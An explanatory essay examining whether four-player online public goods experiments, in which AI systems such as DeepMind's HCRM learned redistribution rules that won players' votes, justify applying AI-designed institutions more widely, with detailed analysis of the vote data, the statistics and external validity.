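# Can small-group economic games justify AI-designed institutions? The external validity of four-player online experiments

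## Public goods games and the question of what they show

In a public goods game, several people each receive some money and decide, privately and simultaneously, how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it among all the players, including any who put nothing in. Economists and psychologists have run versions of the game for more than forty years to study when people will pay for something that benefits everyone. More recently, AI researchers have trained AI systems to write the rule for dividing the fund, let the players vote on that rule, and offered the votes as evidence that an AI can design policies people want.

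The game is a simplified model of a public good. In economics, a good is public if one person can use it without preventing others from using it. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's guide for general readers to that year's economics prize, gives television programmes and uncongested roads as examples. Markets often supply such goods badly because people can use a road, for instance, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Someone who contributes little or nothing but still shares in the benefit is called a free rider.

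### The arithmetic

Four players start with 10 coins each and choose how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64, and each player receives 16. If one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the fund grows from 30 to 48, and each player receives 12. The three contributors end with 12 coins, while the free rider, who also kept the original 10, ends with 22. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 10.

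| Players who keep everything | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 40 |

In every row of the table, a player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 6 coins, and the other three lose 12 between them. Keeping the money therefore pays best whatever the others do (game theorists call this a dominant strategy), although the group as a whole is richest when everybody gives. With one free rider, the contributors still do better than if nobody had given anything, but with two they do worse.

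A single number carries most of this. The marginal per capita return, or MPCR, is what each player gets back from one coin put into the fund, here 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4. A player's earnings in a round are then

10 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

The game is a dilemma when the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is below 1 but the MPCR times the number of players is above 1. Each coin given then leaves the giver worse off and the group as a whole better off.

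### What people do

Selfish and fully rational players would contribute nothing from the start, even in a game of many rounds. If they all know that the tenth round is the last, none of them has a reason to contribute in that round. Contributing in the ninth round to earn goodwill is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

In experiments, however, people tend to contribute at first and then give less as the game goes on. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, the money a player receives at the start of a round. By the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the rest gave close to nothing. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism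 design with Democratic AI*, saw the same decline among online players when the fund was shared equally, using the same group size and multiplier as the example above.

The fall in contributions is better established than its cause. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of AI work in this area by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, attributes it to players noticing, after a few rounds, that giving less earns more. Fehr and Gächter conjectured that many people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more and hate being exploited by free riders. If so, a few selfish players are enough to lower everyone's contributions.

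A decline in contributions does not by itself show whether players are only learning which choices earn them the most or are reacting to one another. In the first case, a rule that changes which choices earn the most should restore contributions almost anywhere. In the second, the rule's success depends on what players expect of one another, and there is no reason to think those expectations are the same everywhere.

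### Letting players punish each other

Fehr and Gächter's experiment added a second stage to each round. After seeing what the rest of their group had given, players could pay to reduce the earnings of others. Each punishment point took away a tenth of what the target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. The players were 112 University of Zurich students in anonymous groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and an MPCR of 0.4. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while the experimenters reshuffled the others every round.

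If players are selfish, the punishment stage should change nothing. Punishing costs money and brings none back, at least in the last round or among people who will not meet again, so nobody should punish or fear being punished. The students punished each other anyway. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
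|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players gave their whole endowment in the last round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Players received more punishment points the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. After being punished, low contributors in fixed groups gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. There was little antisocial punishment in Zurich, meaning that players seldom paid to punish people who had cooperated.

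Higher contributions don't always mean higher earnings, because both the punisher and the person punished lose money. At first, groups earned less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the final two rounds. Had the experiment stopped after three rounds, the conclusion would have been that punishment makes people poorer.

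A far larger study made it clearer how much such details matter. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players, the number of rounds, the MPCR and whether players could chat. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 online participants. Punishment again raised average contributions, from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. To compare earnings across versions, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in a first wave of games. In a second wave, with new designs and several groups playing each one, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and of borderline statistical significance.

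The variation between designs matters more here than the average. In the second wave, punishment raised one design's result from 0.63 to 0.81 and lowered another's from 0.72 to 0.40. Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help or hurt. The cost and strength of punishment, which experimenters had studied extensively, had almost no predictive value.

Without punishment, the online players gave 73 percent of their endowment, while the Zurich students gave about 19 percent in reshuffled groups and 38 percent in fixed ones. The two studies differed in their participants, chat windows, group sizes and MPCRs, and we can't tell from these figures alone which of these caused the gap.

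### Two kinds of validity

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* describes an experiment as research in which the investigator manipulates some variables and observes the effect on others. An experiment has internal validity to the degree that the manipulation caused the observed change. It has external validity to the degree that the same cause would have the same effect with other people, in other settings, and with other forms of the treatment and measures of the outcome.

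The Zurich experiment is strong on internal validity. The same people played under both rules, some in one order and some in the other, and contributions jumped or dropped as soon as the rule changed. The two conditions also differed in information, because players saw each member's contribution in the punishment rounds but only the group total in the others. In a working paper under the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had checked whether this mattered by running two extra sessions in which players saw every contribution but could not punish. These players gave as much as those who saw only the total.

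None of this settles whether the result would hold among pensioners, or in a village that has to maintain an irrigation channel. Care over internal validity can even make that harder to judge. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) observe that a randomized experiment often helps internal validity but hampers external validity. Putting anonymous strangers at identical screens, with the same instructions and punishment prices, allows a clean comparison, but it is very different from how most people share things.

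A result from one public goods game may not carry over to another, so external validity can be a problem even before anyone applies the result outside the laboratory. Alsobay and colleagues drew their players from the same online pool and changed only the design of the game, yet the effect of punishment on earnings ranged from large and positive to large and negative.

### Rules as something to design

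A punishment stage is a rule that someone chose to add to the game. To economists, an institution is a standing set of rules that determines who may do what and who gets what, such as a tax schedule, an auction procedure or a voting system. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from the outcome a designer wants and works back to rules that would produce it, given that people act in their own interest and may know things the designer does not. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Contributing to a common fund fits that definition if each contribution is treated as a message. The outcome is what each player gets back, and the redistribution rule determines it.

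A small change in an auction's rules can change how people bid. If two buyers each submit one sealed bid and the higher bidder pays their own bid, both have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the loser's bid instead, rational buyers do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, as Tacchetti and colleagues explain.

Results of this kind rest on strong assumptions about how people reason, and they quickly become hard to derive. The auction that earns a seller the most is only partly known even for two bidders and two items. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations with artificial agents in place of people, but the results then depend on whether the agents behave like people. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the AI Economist, a system that learned a tax policy by trying it out on simulated workers. It set marginal rates above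 50 percent for every income level and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes, a policy no government seems likely to adopt. Experiments with real players were one way to avoid relying on simulated behavior.

### Why a vote

Another reason to bring in people was that humans disagree about values, and about redistribution as much as anything. If researchers who want an AI system to act in line with human values pick its goal themselves, the system ends up with their politics. This problem is older than AI. The Nobel Prize guide warns that those with the power to select an institution may choose one that suits their own interests.

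Koster and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that people play for real money under two redistribution rules and then vote for the one they preferred. The AI would learn to write rules that win such votes. The vote count gives the learning system a number to maximise, and the money gives players a reason to take their choices seriously. This approach also means the researchers don't have to define a fair share themselves.

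Researchers still chose the game, the starting endowments, the rules on the ballot and the people who would vote. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, concede part of this when they say that researchers must decide whom to sample and how to combine the participants' preferences. They also call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

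Koster and colleagues reject the idea that their results support "AI government". They present the method as research and do not propose putting an AI in charge of public policy. But they also write that it may be useful for designing social and economic policies that most people would prefer. That claim extends well beyond a coin game among four strangers, and the experiment supports it only if the players' votes are evidence about something outside the game. What must be true for a vote among four online players to count as a reason to adopt a rule for a society?

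## Experiments in which an AI wrote the rules for four players

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the DeepMind study, describes a session of 34 rounds that took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. Players had spent thirty rounds with the same three strangers before they voted, and nobody had told them what either rule was.

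In each group, one head player received 10 coins every round. The three tail players all received the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, so at 10 all four players had equal endowments. The head player was chosen at random, and endowments stayed the same throughout the session. Players chose how much to put into a common fund with the usual multiplier of 1.6.

The first ten rounds were a tutorial in which the fund was shared equally. A "referee" divided the fund for the next ten rounds, and a second referee divided it for the ten after that. Each referee was a redistribution rule, one from the AI and the other written by people, and their order varied between groups. Players knew them only as A and B, each with its own colour and symbol. After every round, the screen showed what an equal split would have paid each person beside what the referee had paid, and players had to infer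 the rule from those numbers.

Each player then voted for A or B, and a lottery weighted by the votes decided which one the group would use for four more paid rounds. If three of the four players voted for A, it had a 75 percent chance of being chosen. Players could not gain by voting strategically, because every vote for a rule raised its chances by the same 25 percentage points.

Starting everyone on equal shares could have biased the comparison by making the equal split look normal and anything else look like interference. The researchers checked this by adding a block of rounds under a different rule after the tutorial. Players behaved almost identically, and they still preferred the AI's rule in the conditions checked.

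### Three rules written by people

Koster and colleagues tested the AI's rule against three simple rules, which they named after positions in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, regardless of how much each player gave. The libertarian rule gives each player back 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave, on the view that people are accountable for their choices but not for how much they started with.

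Suppose the head player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the three tail players have 4 each and give all of them. The contributions come to 17 coins and the fund to 27.2. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave, so the head player receives 0.5/3.5 of it.

| Rule | Head player is paid | Each tail player is paid | Head player ends the round with | Each tail player ends the round with |
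|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The libertarian rule ends the dilemma by returning 1.6 coins to each player for every coin they contribute. Contributing everything therefore earns a player the most whatever the others do, and no one can free ride. The rule also preserves the head player's advantage.

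The liberal egalitarian rule does more for the tail players, at the head player's expense. If all four players give everything, the fund is 35.2 coins and each receives 8.8. Tail players gain because they gave only 4 coins each, but the head player gave 10 and would have done better to keep them all.

People responded much as these sums suggest. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell as usual under equal sharing, but head players gave more and more over the ten rounds under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less under this rule when the others were poorer. A rule designed to win votes therefore has to appeal to tail players, who are three of the four voters, without taking too much from the head player. The head player has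 the most to put in, and taking too much leaves little to share out.

### How the AI learned its rule

The researchers first collected data from about 4,000 pilot participants, who played under a variety of rules and endowments. They used this data to train virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people play. Each virtual player received everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, and output a probability for each number of coins it might contribute next. It also voted, using a formula that made it more likely to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its endowment.

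A second neural network then learned to divide the fund. In each round it received the four players' endowments, their contributions and the fraction each had given, and it produced four shares adding up to 100 percent. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system step by step to earn more reward, in this case the expected number of votes from the virtual players. Training took 10,000 adjustments, each based on 512 simulated games under the network's rule, or about five million games in all, more than real people could have played.

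Finally, the researchers tried the rule on new people, added their play to the data and repeated the cycle. They called the resulting rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

To count votes in training, the AI's rule needed an opponent. Koster and colleagues looked for the strongest one in a family of rules that vary along two dimensions. The first is how far a player's payout depends on their own giving, as opposed to everyone else's:

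payout = 1.6 × [*w* × own contribution + (1 − *w*) × average contribution of the other three]

With *w* = 1 this is the libertarian rule, and with *w* = ¼ it is the strict egalitarian one. The second dimension partly or wholly replaces coins with fractions of the endowment, then rescales the result so that the payouts still add up to the fund. With fractions only and *w* = 1, the rule is liberal egalitarian. The liberal egalitarian rule won a simulated tournament among virtual players, so it became the opponent in training.

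Like its training opponent, the HCRM pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they give, which favours the tail players. The main difference is that the HCRM returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. The head player in the worked example gave exactly half, so is right at that threshold. The network had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not punish or reward players for their past contributions. Memory was left out deliberately to keep the rule simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional chart.

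No rule in the researchers' family has a threshold like this. A person could have written "liberal egalitarian, but you must give at least half", but nobody tested such a rule. Players voted on the AI's rule against three well-known principles, which are easier to beat than the best rule a person could write for this game.

### The votes

New players preferred the HCRM to all three. It won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian mechanism (66.2 percent), 450 of 740 against the libertarian one (60.8 percent) and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian one (54.5 percent). Four people who have just played together do not vote independently, so the researchers tested significance using whole groups. All three results were significant (p < 0.001).

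The preprint by Koster and colleagues breaks the votes down by endowment:

| Endowments | HCRM against strict egalitarian | HCRM against libertarian | HCRM against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 84 of 148 (56.8%) | 92 of 148 (62.2%) | 162 of 372 (43.5%) |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 121 of 172 (70.3%) | 96 of 144 (66.7%) | 172 of 332 (51.8%) |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 93 of 148 (62.8%) | 91 of 156 (58.3%) | 191 of 328 (58.2%) |
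| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 99 of 144 (68.8%) | 92 of 160 (57.5%) | 186 of 364 (51.1%) |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 116 of 164 (70.7%) | 79 of 132 (59.8%) | 240 of 372 (64.5%) |

The last column adds up to 951 votes out of 1,768, but the published total is 1,744. The larger number fits the study's overall count of participants and would put the AI's share at 53.8 percent.

When everyone has 10 coins, giving a certain fraction is the same as giving a certain number of coins, so the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical. The HCRM comfortably won the vote against that rule under both names. Tacchetti and colleagues note that in this equal condition the AI's rule paid generous givers more than they were due, and suggest that this helped players learn sooner that giving pays.

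Without the equal groups, the HCRM's share of the vote against liberal egalitarian drops to 50.9 percent (711 of 1,396 votes). In the most unequal groups it lost. (The journal version pools the two most unequal conditions, reports 47.4 percent and finds no reliable difference.) Unequal endowments make redistribution contentious, and where endowments were unequal the AI did about as well as a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Its clear victories were over equal sharing, which invites free riding, and over a libertarian rule that does nothing for the three poorer voters.

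### Against human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could do the AI's job. They recruited 61 former players as referees and gave them up to an hour of training, including a quiz and three practice games with virtual players. After each practice game, the referees learned how many votes they had won. They then divided the fund each round for real groups and earned £2 per vote. Each group played one game under a human referee and one under the HCRM, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The researchers delayed the HCRM's decisions by times they had recorded from people, so that players would not favour it for its speed.

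The HCRM won 62.4 percent of the votes. The human referees tied payouts to contributions less closely than the AI did. They were reluctant to give the head player very little and under-rewarded tail players who gave generously from a small endowment.

Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because they had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing and, unlike the HCRM, could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds. But the referees had three practice games, while the AI had millions, and they decided each division as they went. Institutions seldom work like that. A tax office, for example, applies a published schedule rather than deciding every year what each household deserves. With these same endowments, the HCRM had only narrowly beaten the liberal egalitarian rule, winning 172 of 332 votes. That rule might well have beaten the referees too,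 but nobody tested this. The result is better evidence that players like consistent rules than that an AI is needed to write them.

### Training without a chosen opponent

In the earlier 2022 study, researchers picked the opponent for training and most of the rules that the pilot players experienced. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid making either choice. They started with an untrained network that divided the fund arbitrarily. Groups of four played two ten-round games under this rule and voted for the game they preferred. The rule and endowments were the same in both games, so only the players' own behaviour could make one better than the other.

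Those chance differences were enough to learn from. The researchers trained virtual players on the contributions and votes, then improved the rule through simulated elections against copies of itself. New people then played under the improved rule. This cycle ran seven times, with 1,656 players, and cost about $40,000.

In a final test with new players, the resulting rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). This narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, so Balaguer and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe their rule as preferred to the liberal egalitarian one.

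The rule ended up close to the HCRM with about a quarter of the data, and it too came to penalise people who gave little. In a group where the tail players have 8 coins and give 2 while the head player gives nothing, the rule still paid the head player about 17 percent of the fund after the fourth cycle, but 6.1 percent after the seventh. Two different training procedures produced much the same penalty, which makes it less likely that the HCRM's threshold was an accident of the opponent it trained against. Both procedures used the same game and range of endowments, however, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would win votes elsewhere.

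*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a rule to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes. The simulated players started with random habits and adjusted to the rule over ten rounds, and the AI was scored on the whole period of adjustment. With 236 groups of real people, the rule produced higher earnings than equal sharing, random sharing or two proportional rules. However, random choices replaced those of players who dropped out. The researchers removed 39 percent of all responses for this reason, but the remaining players had been reacting to them.

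Since the fund always goes back to the players in full, total earnings in this game depend only on how much people contribute. The libertarian rule already makes it profitable for everyone to contribute everything, so another rule can improve on it mostly by getting people to contribute sooner. A designer has more scope when players' actions in one round affect how much there is to share in the next.

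### A common pool that can run dry

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units. Each round, a "manager" allocates units to the players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. The returned units grow by 40 percent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units, and once it is empty it stays empty.

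If the manager always hands out the entire pool, players can keep it full by returning five-sevenths of what they receive, which leaves them about 29 percent. Together they earn 57 units a round for as long as the game lasts. If all four players instead keep everything in the first round, they take 200 units and the game ends. A group that returns five-sevenths has earned more than that by the fourth round. But a player who keeps more than 29 percent while the others do not does better still, so the temptation to free ride is the same as in a public goods game.

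The researchers wrote three rules for the manager. The equal rule offers each player a quarter of the pool. The proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule is halfway between the two. The equal rule lets free riders go unpunished. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once is permanently excluded, because they receive nothing in the next round and so have nothing to return.

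As before, the AI manager trained on virtual players, but it now had a memory, and its reward was the total amount the players kept over 40 rounds, with no votes involved. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule, and did not know how many rounds there would be. The table shows how many games still had players receiving offers at the end, and how unequal the takings were on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone took home the same amount.

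| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues write that 65 percent of the AI's 40 games lasted and that "55% of these" kept all four players. They probably mean 55 percent of all 40 games, which is 22, because 65 percent of 40 is 26, and 55 percent of 26 is not a whole number.

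Players under the AI manager earned about 150 percent more than players under the proportional rule, the highest-earning of the other three. The equal and mixed rules had the lowest inequality only because most of their games collapsed and left everyone with little. The games that lasted under the proportional rule did so by losing players, often until only one was left to maintain the pool.

When the pool was low, the AI manager favoured players who returned a lot, and as the pool filled up, it shared more equally. It cut off players who kept too much, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. Among the games that lasted, higher takings went with less inequality under the AI manager (a correlation of −0.5) but with more inequality under the proportional rule (0.69).

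### Turning the AI's rule into a formula

Having seen what the AI manager did, the researchers wrote a formula to imitate it. It mixes equal and proportional offers, and the weight on the equal part depends on how full the pool is:

weight on equal offers = (units in the pool ÷ 200)^22

They chose an exponent of 22 because it produced the highest takings among virtual players. With an exponent this high, the equal part of the formula shrinks quickly as the pool empties. When the pool is full, everyone receives the same amount. The equal part has a weight of about a third when the pool is 95 percent full, and only a tenth at 90 percent. Below that, the rule is almost purely proportional. However, a player who has dropped out can return once the others have refilled the pool.

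In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the formula matched the AI on total takings and distributed them more equally. The researchers then retrained the AI on a larger set of human play and ran a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule. The retrained AI produced modestly higher takings than the formula (p < 0.05), but the formula again produced more equal results. Players also said they preferred the formula.

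Forty rounds still gives players little experience with an institution. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. Half had the retrained AI manager, and half had the proportional rule with an explanation that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 percent. Groups with the AI earned more in all three games, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third while the other groups' earnings fell. This counts against the worry that the AI's advantage depends on players being new to it. The experiment did not include the formula, so we don't know whether groups using it would have improved with practice in the same way.

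The common-pool study is better evidence for AI as a source of ideas than for AI as a manager. The AI came up with a pattern that the researchers' first three rules lacked: be strict when the pool is low, generous when it is full, and let people back in. Once the researchers had seen this pattern, they could get most of the benefit from a one-line formula. A community could read that formula, argue about it and change the exponent. Koster and colleagues conclude similarly that such methods could help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

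### From groups of four to networks

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had an AI planner recommend which connections to make or break in networks of 16 people. By the end of the game, the cooperation rate was 77.7 percent with the AI and 42.8 percent in networks that never changed. The planner took a conciliatory approach to defectors, whereas earlier strategies had kept them away from cooperators. Only 13 groups played with the AI, but their results show that an AI planner can work in groups of more than four people.

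*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses an AI planner to search for ways to allocate resources in a computer model of a network. The best way to treat a player depends on their position in that network. Players at the edge need protection from poverty traps, while redistribution has to stop the best-connected players from accumulating too much. These differences in position cannot arise when four players all share one fund, so an experiment of that kind cannot show whether a rule handles them well.

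### What the researchers propose, and what they don't

Koster and colleagues reject "AI government". They distinguish between developing a policy and putting it into effect, and leave the second to elected people. Their preprint adds that humans should choose the rules an AI competes against, study the economic effects of what it produces, and decide whether it is safe and fair enough to use. The journal abstract is more cautious than the preprint's, calling the approach "a proof of concept" rather than "a promising method" for policy innovation.

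"Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" acknowledges that a system trained to win majorities may neglect minorities. It suggests that the danger is less acute in its game, where the disadvantaged are the majority, and that designers could build protections for minorities into the AI's objective. The game also gave its own minority some protection, because the head player was outnumbered three to one but supplied much of the money and could stop contributing if a rule became too harsh. A rule that ignored the head player therefore cost the tail players money too. A minority with nothing to withhold would lack this leverage, and the votes don't show how an AI trained in this way would treat it.

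The 2022 study also left open whether players would have voted differently had they known that one referee was an AI, or judged the rules differently had someone explained them in words. Real voters usually have to choose between policies based on descriptions, before they have lived under them. The later common-pool experiments included written explanations, but the one for the AI manager described only its goal, which was for all players to make as much money as possible.

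Balaguer and colleagues point out that their training method works only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people. A benefits system that divided money arbitrarily could ruin people, while the same fault in a half-hour coin game does little harm. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will shape a rule may act differently to get the rule they want. They also report that researchers in the field do not consider AI-designed mechanisms ready for real use, especially in areas such as wealth redistribution and public health.

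In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues say that success in a stylised game does not guarantee success in more complex settings. Their examples of where the method might be tried next are auctions, recommendation algorithms, incentives for contributors to online communities, and queues at amusement parks.

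## What the players' votes measure

A player may have voted for the HCRM because they thought it shared money fairly, or only because it paid well. Koster and colleagues collected a good deal of evidence about which reason it was.

### What predicted a vote

In the supplement to the 2022 preprint, Koster and colleagues report a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several factors shifts the odds of a yes-or-no choice. The factors were the differences between a player's two referees in the player's payout relative to their endowment, that payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. The table gives each factor's t-statistic, which usually counts as significant if it is beyond about 2 in either direction. The last row comes from a further contest, against a "rational mechanism" that an AI had learned from simulated players who pursued only their own earnings.

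| Rival to the HCRM | Own payout relative to endowment | Own payout in coins | Group's total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 |
| Rational mechanism | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

Payout relative to endowment was the only factor that mattered to the votes against every rival. The absolute payout in coins also mattered against two of the rivals, while the group's contributions mattered against none. The researchers also tried models that included inequality within the group and the other players' payouts, but these fitted the votes less well.

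A player's endowment was the same under both referees, so dividing payouts by it cannot change which referee paid that player more. It changes only how much a given difference counts. Two extra coins count for more for a player who starts each round with 2 than for one who starts with 10. Measuring payouts against endowments is therefore not a judgement of fairness, though it sounds like one.

After voting, players answered seven questions about the referees, such as which would be fairer and which would lead to everyone doing better. Every answer predicted the vote except the one about which referee was more lenient. "Which referee will lead to you individually doing better?" was by far the strongest predictor, with a t-statistic of about 26. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The answers about fairness are hard to use as evidence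 of motives beyond self-interest, because players gave them just after voting, and people who have done well under a rule can easily come to think it fair.

Self-interest of this kind is enough to produce a redistributive rule. In training, the chance that a virtual player voted for the AI's rule was

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × *d*))

where *d* is how much more that rule had paid the player over ten rounds than its opponent had, measured in endowments. Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and both rules pay everyone the same. Each player is equally likely to vote either way, so the AI can expect two votes. Now let the AI's rule take 6 coins from the head player over the ten rounds and give 2 to each tail player, with contributions unchanged. Each tail player has gained a full endowment, and their chance of voting for the AI's rule rises to 80 percent. The head player has lost six-tenths of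 an endowment, and the chance there drops to 30 percent. The AI can now expect 2.7 votes. Among four players with 10 coins each, the same transfer would leave it with 2.0.

Equality does not affect how any of these simulated voters votes, so the HCRM's favourable treatment of poorer players is no evidence that the people who voted for it wanted a more equal society.

Payouts don't fully explain the votes. In simulated elections, the HCRM won between 51 and 52 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at all five levels of inequality, but its share among real players varied widely. When the HCRM faced the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the three factors in the regressions also left some of the preference for it unexplained. Players may have liked a rule that penalises free riders, which is how Koster and colleagues interpret its popularity. But the virtual players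 may also have been poor predictors of how much real people would contribute.

### A lottery in place of a majority

The votes only set the odds in a lottery, which is equivalent to drawing one player at random and giving the whole group that player's choice of referee. Koster and colleagues nonetheless call the vote a majoritarian election, and Tacchetti and colleagues write that it used "a simple majority rule". When the three tail players agree and the head player disagrees, the head player's choice still wins a quarter of the time, whereas under majority rule it would never win.

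With only two options, honest voting is the best policy under majority rule too. But under the lottery every vote makes a difference, while in a four-person majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss, a player's vote matters only if the other three split two to one.

The published percentages are shares of votes pooled across groups, so a rule can win more than half of the votes but lose in most groups. Suppose ten groups of four players vote. In four groups every player chooses rule A, and in the other six only one player does. Rule A then has 22 of 40 votes, or 55 percent, but rule B has a majority in six of the ten groups. The HCRM won 54.5 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, but we can't tell from that figure how many groups would have chosen it by majority vote.

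### Equal and unequal groups

That overall margin also combines very different results. The HCRM received 64.5 percent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule when everyone had 10 coins, and 43.5 percent when the tail players had 2. According to Koster and colleagues, endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 have a Gini coefficient of 0.38, roughly that of Russia today. The coefficient is only 0.20 for endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and 0.11 and 0.04 for the remaining unequal sets. So most players voted for the rule written by people only in the one condition that resembles the inequality of an actual country.

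Koster and colleagues used one-tailed tests in the journal article, which could not have detected such a defeat because they can show that the HCRM was more popular than a rival but not that it was less popular. They also pooled the two most unequal conditions, which gave P = 0.897 and made the defeat harder to see. For the most unequal condition alone, a rough calculation that treats the 372 votes as independent puts the probability of so wide a gap arising by chance, in either direction, at about 1.3 percent. Votes within a group are not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

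The cause may be the tail players' small endowments rather than inequality. Tail players with 2 coins can give only 0, 1 or 2, so a rule that withholds money from anyone who gives less than half has few levels of giving to respond to. In the researchers' simulations, the liberal egalitarian rule was best for these endowments. A game with 50, 10, 10 and 10 coins would be just as unequal but would give tail players more amounts to choose from, so it could show which explanation is right.

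### Stakeholders and spectators

*Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?* distinguishes impartial spectators, who judge a division in which they have no stake, from implicated stakeholders, who stand to gain or lose from it. The same person can choose quite differently in the two positions.

*Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (Durante, Putterman and van der Weele, 2013) put 336 students at Brown University in both. In groups of 21, the students faced provisional incomes from $0.11 to $100, in proportion to pre-tax incomes in the United States. Each chose a tax rate between 0 and 100 percent, with the proceeds to be shared equally. If collecting the tax cost nothing, a rate of 50 percent would take the richest student from $100 to $59.90 and the poorest from $0.11 to just under $10. The experimenters applied the rate chosen by one randomly drawn student, so there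 was no majority vote here either.

The students first chose a tax rate as spectators, whose own pay did not depend on the redistribution. In some sessions they had to pay a fee that rose with the tax rate, and most were willing to give up some money to reduce inequality among the others. They then chose a rate that would also apply to themselves, before they knew their incomes. In seven of the sixteen sessions they chose a third time, after learning their rank, and strongly tended to pick whatever rate maximised their own earnings, although social concerns still had some influence.

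Durante and colleagues estimated that the students gave 81 percent of the weight to their own income, 15 percent to the risk to that income, 3 percent to the income of the poorest, and 1 percent to the group's total income. The students always made the spectator choice first, and the researchers acknowledge that this order may have affected the later choices.

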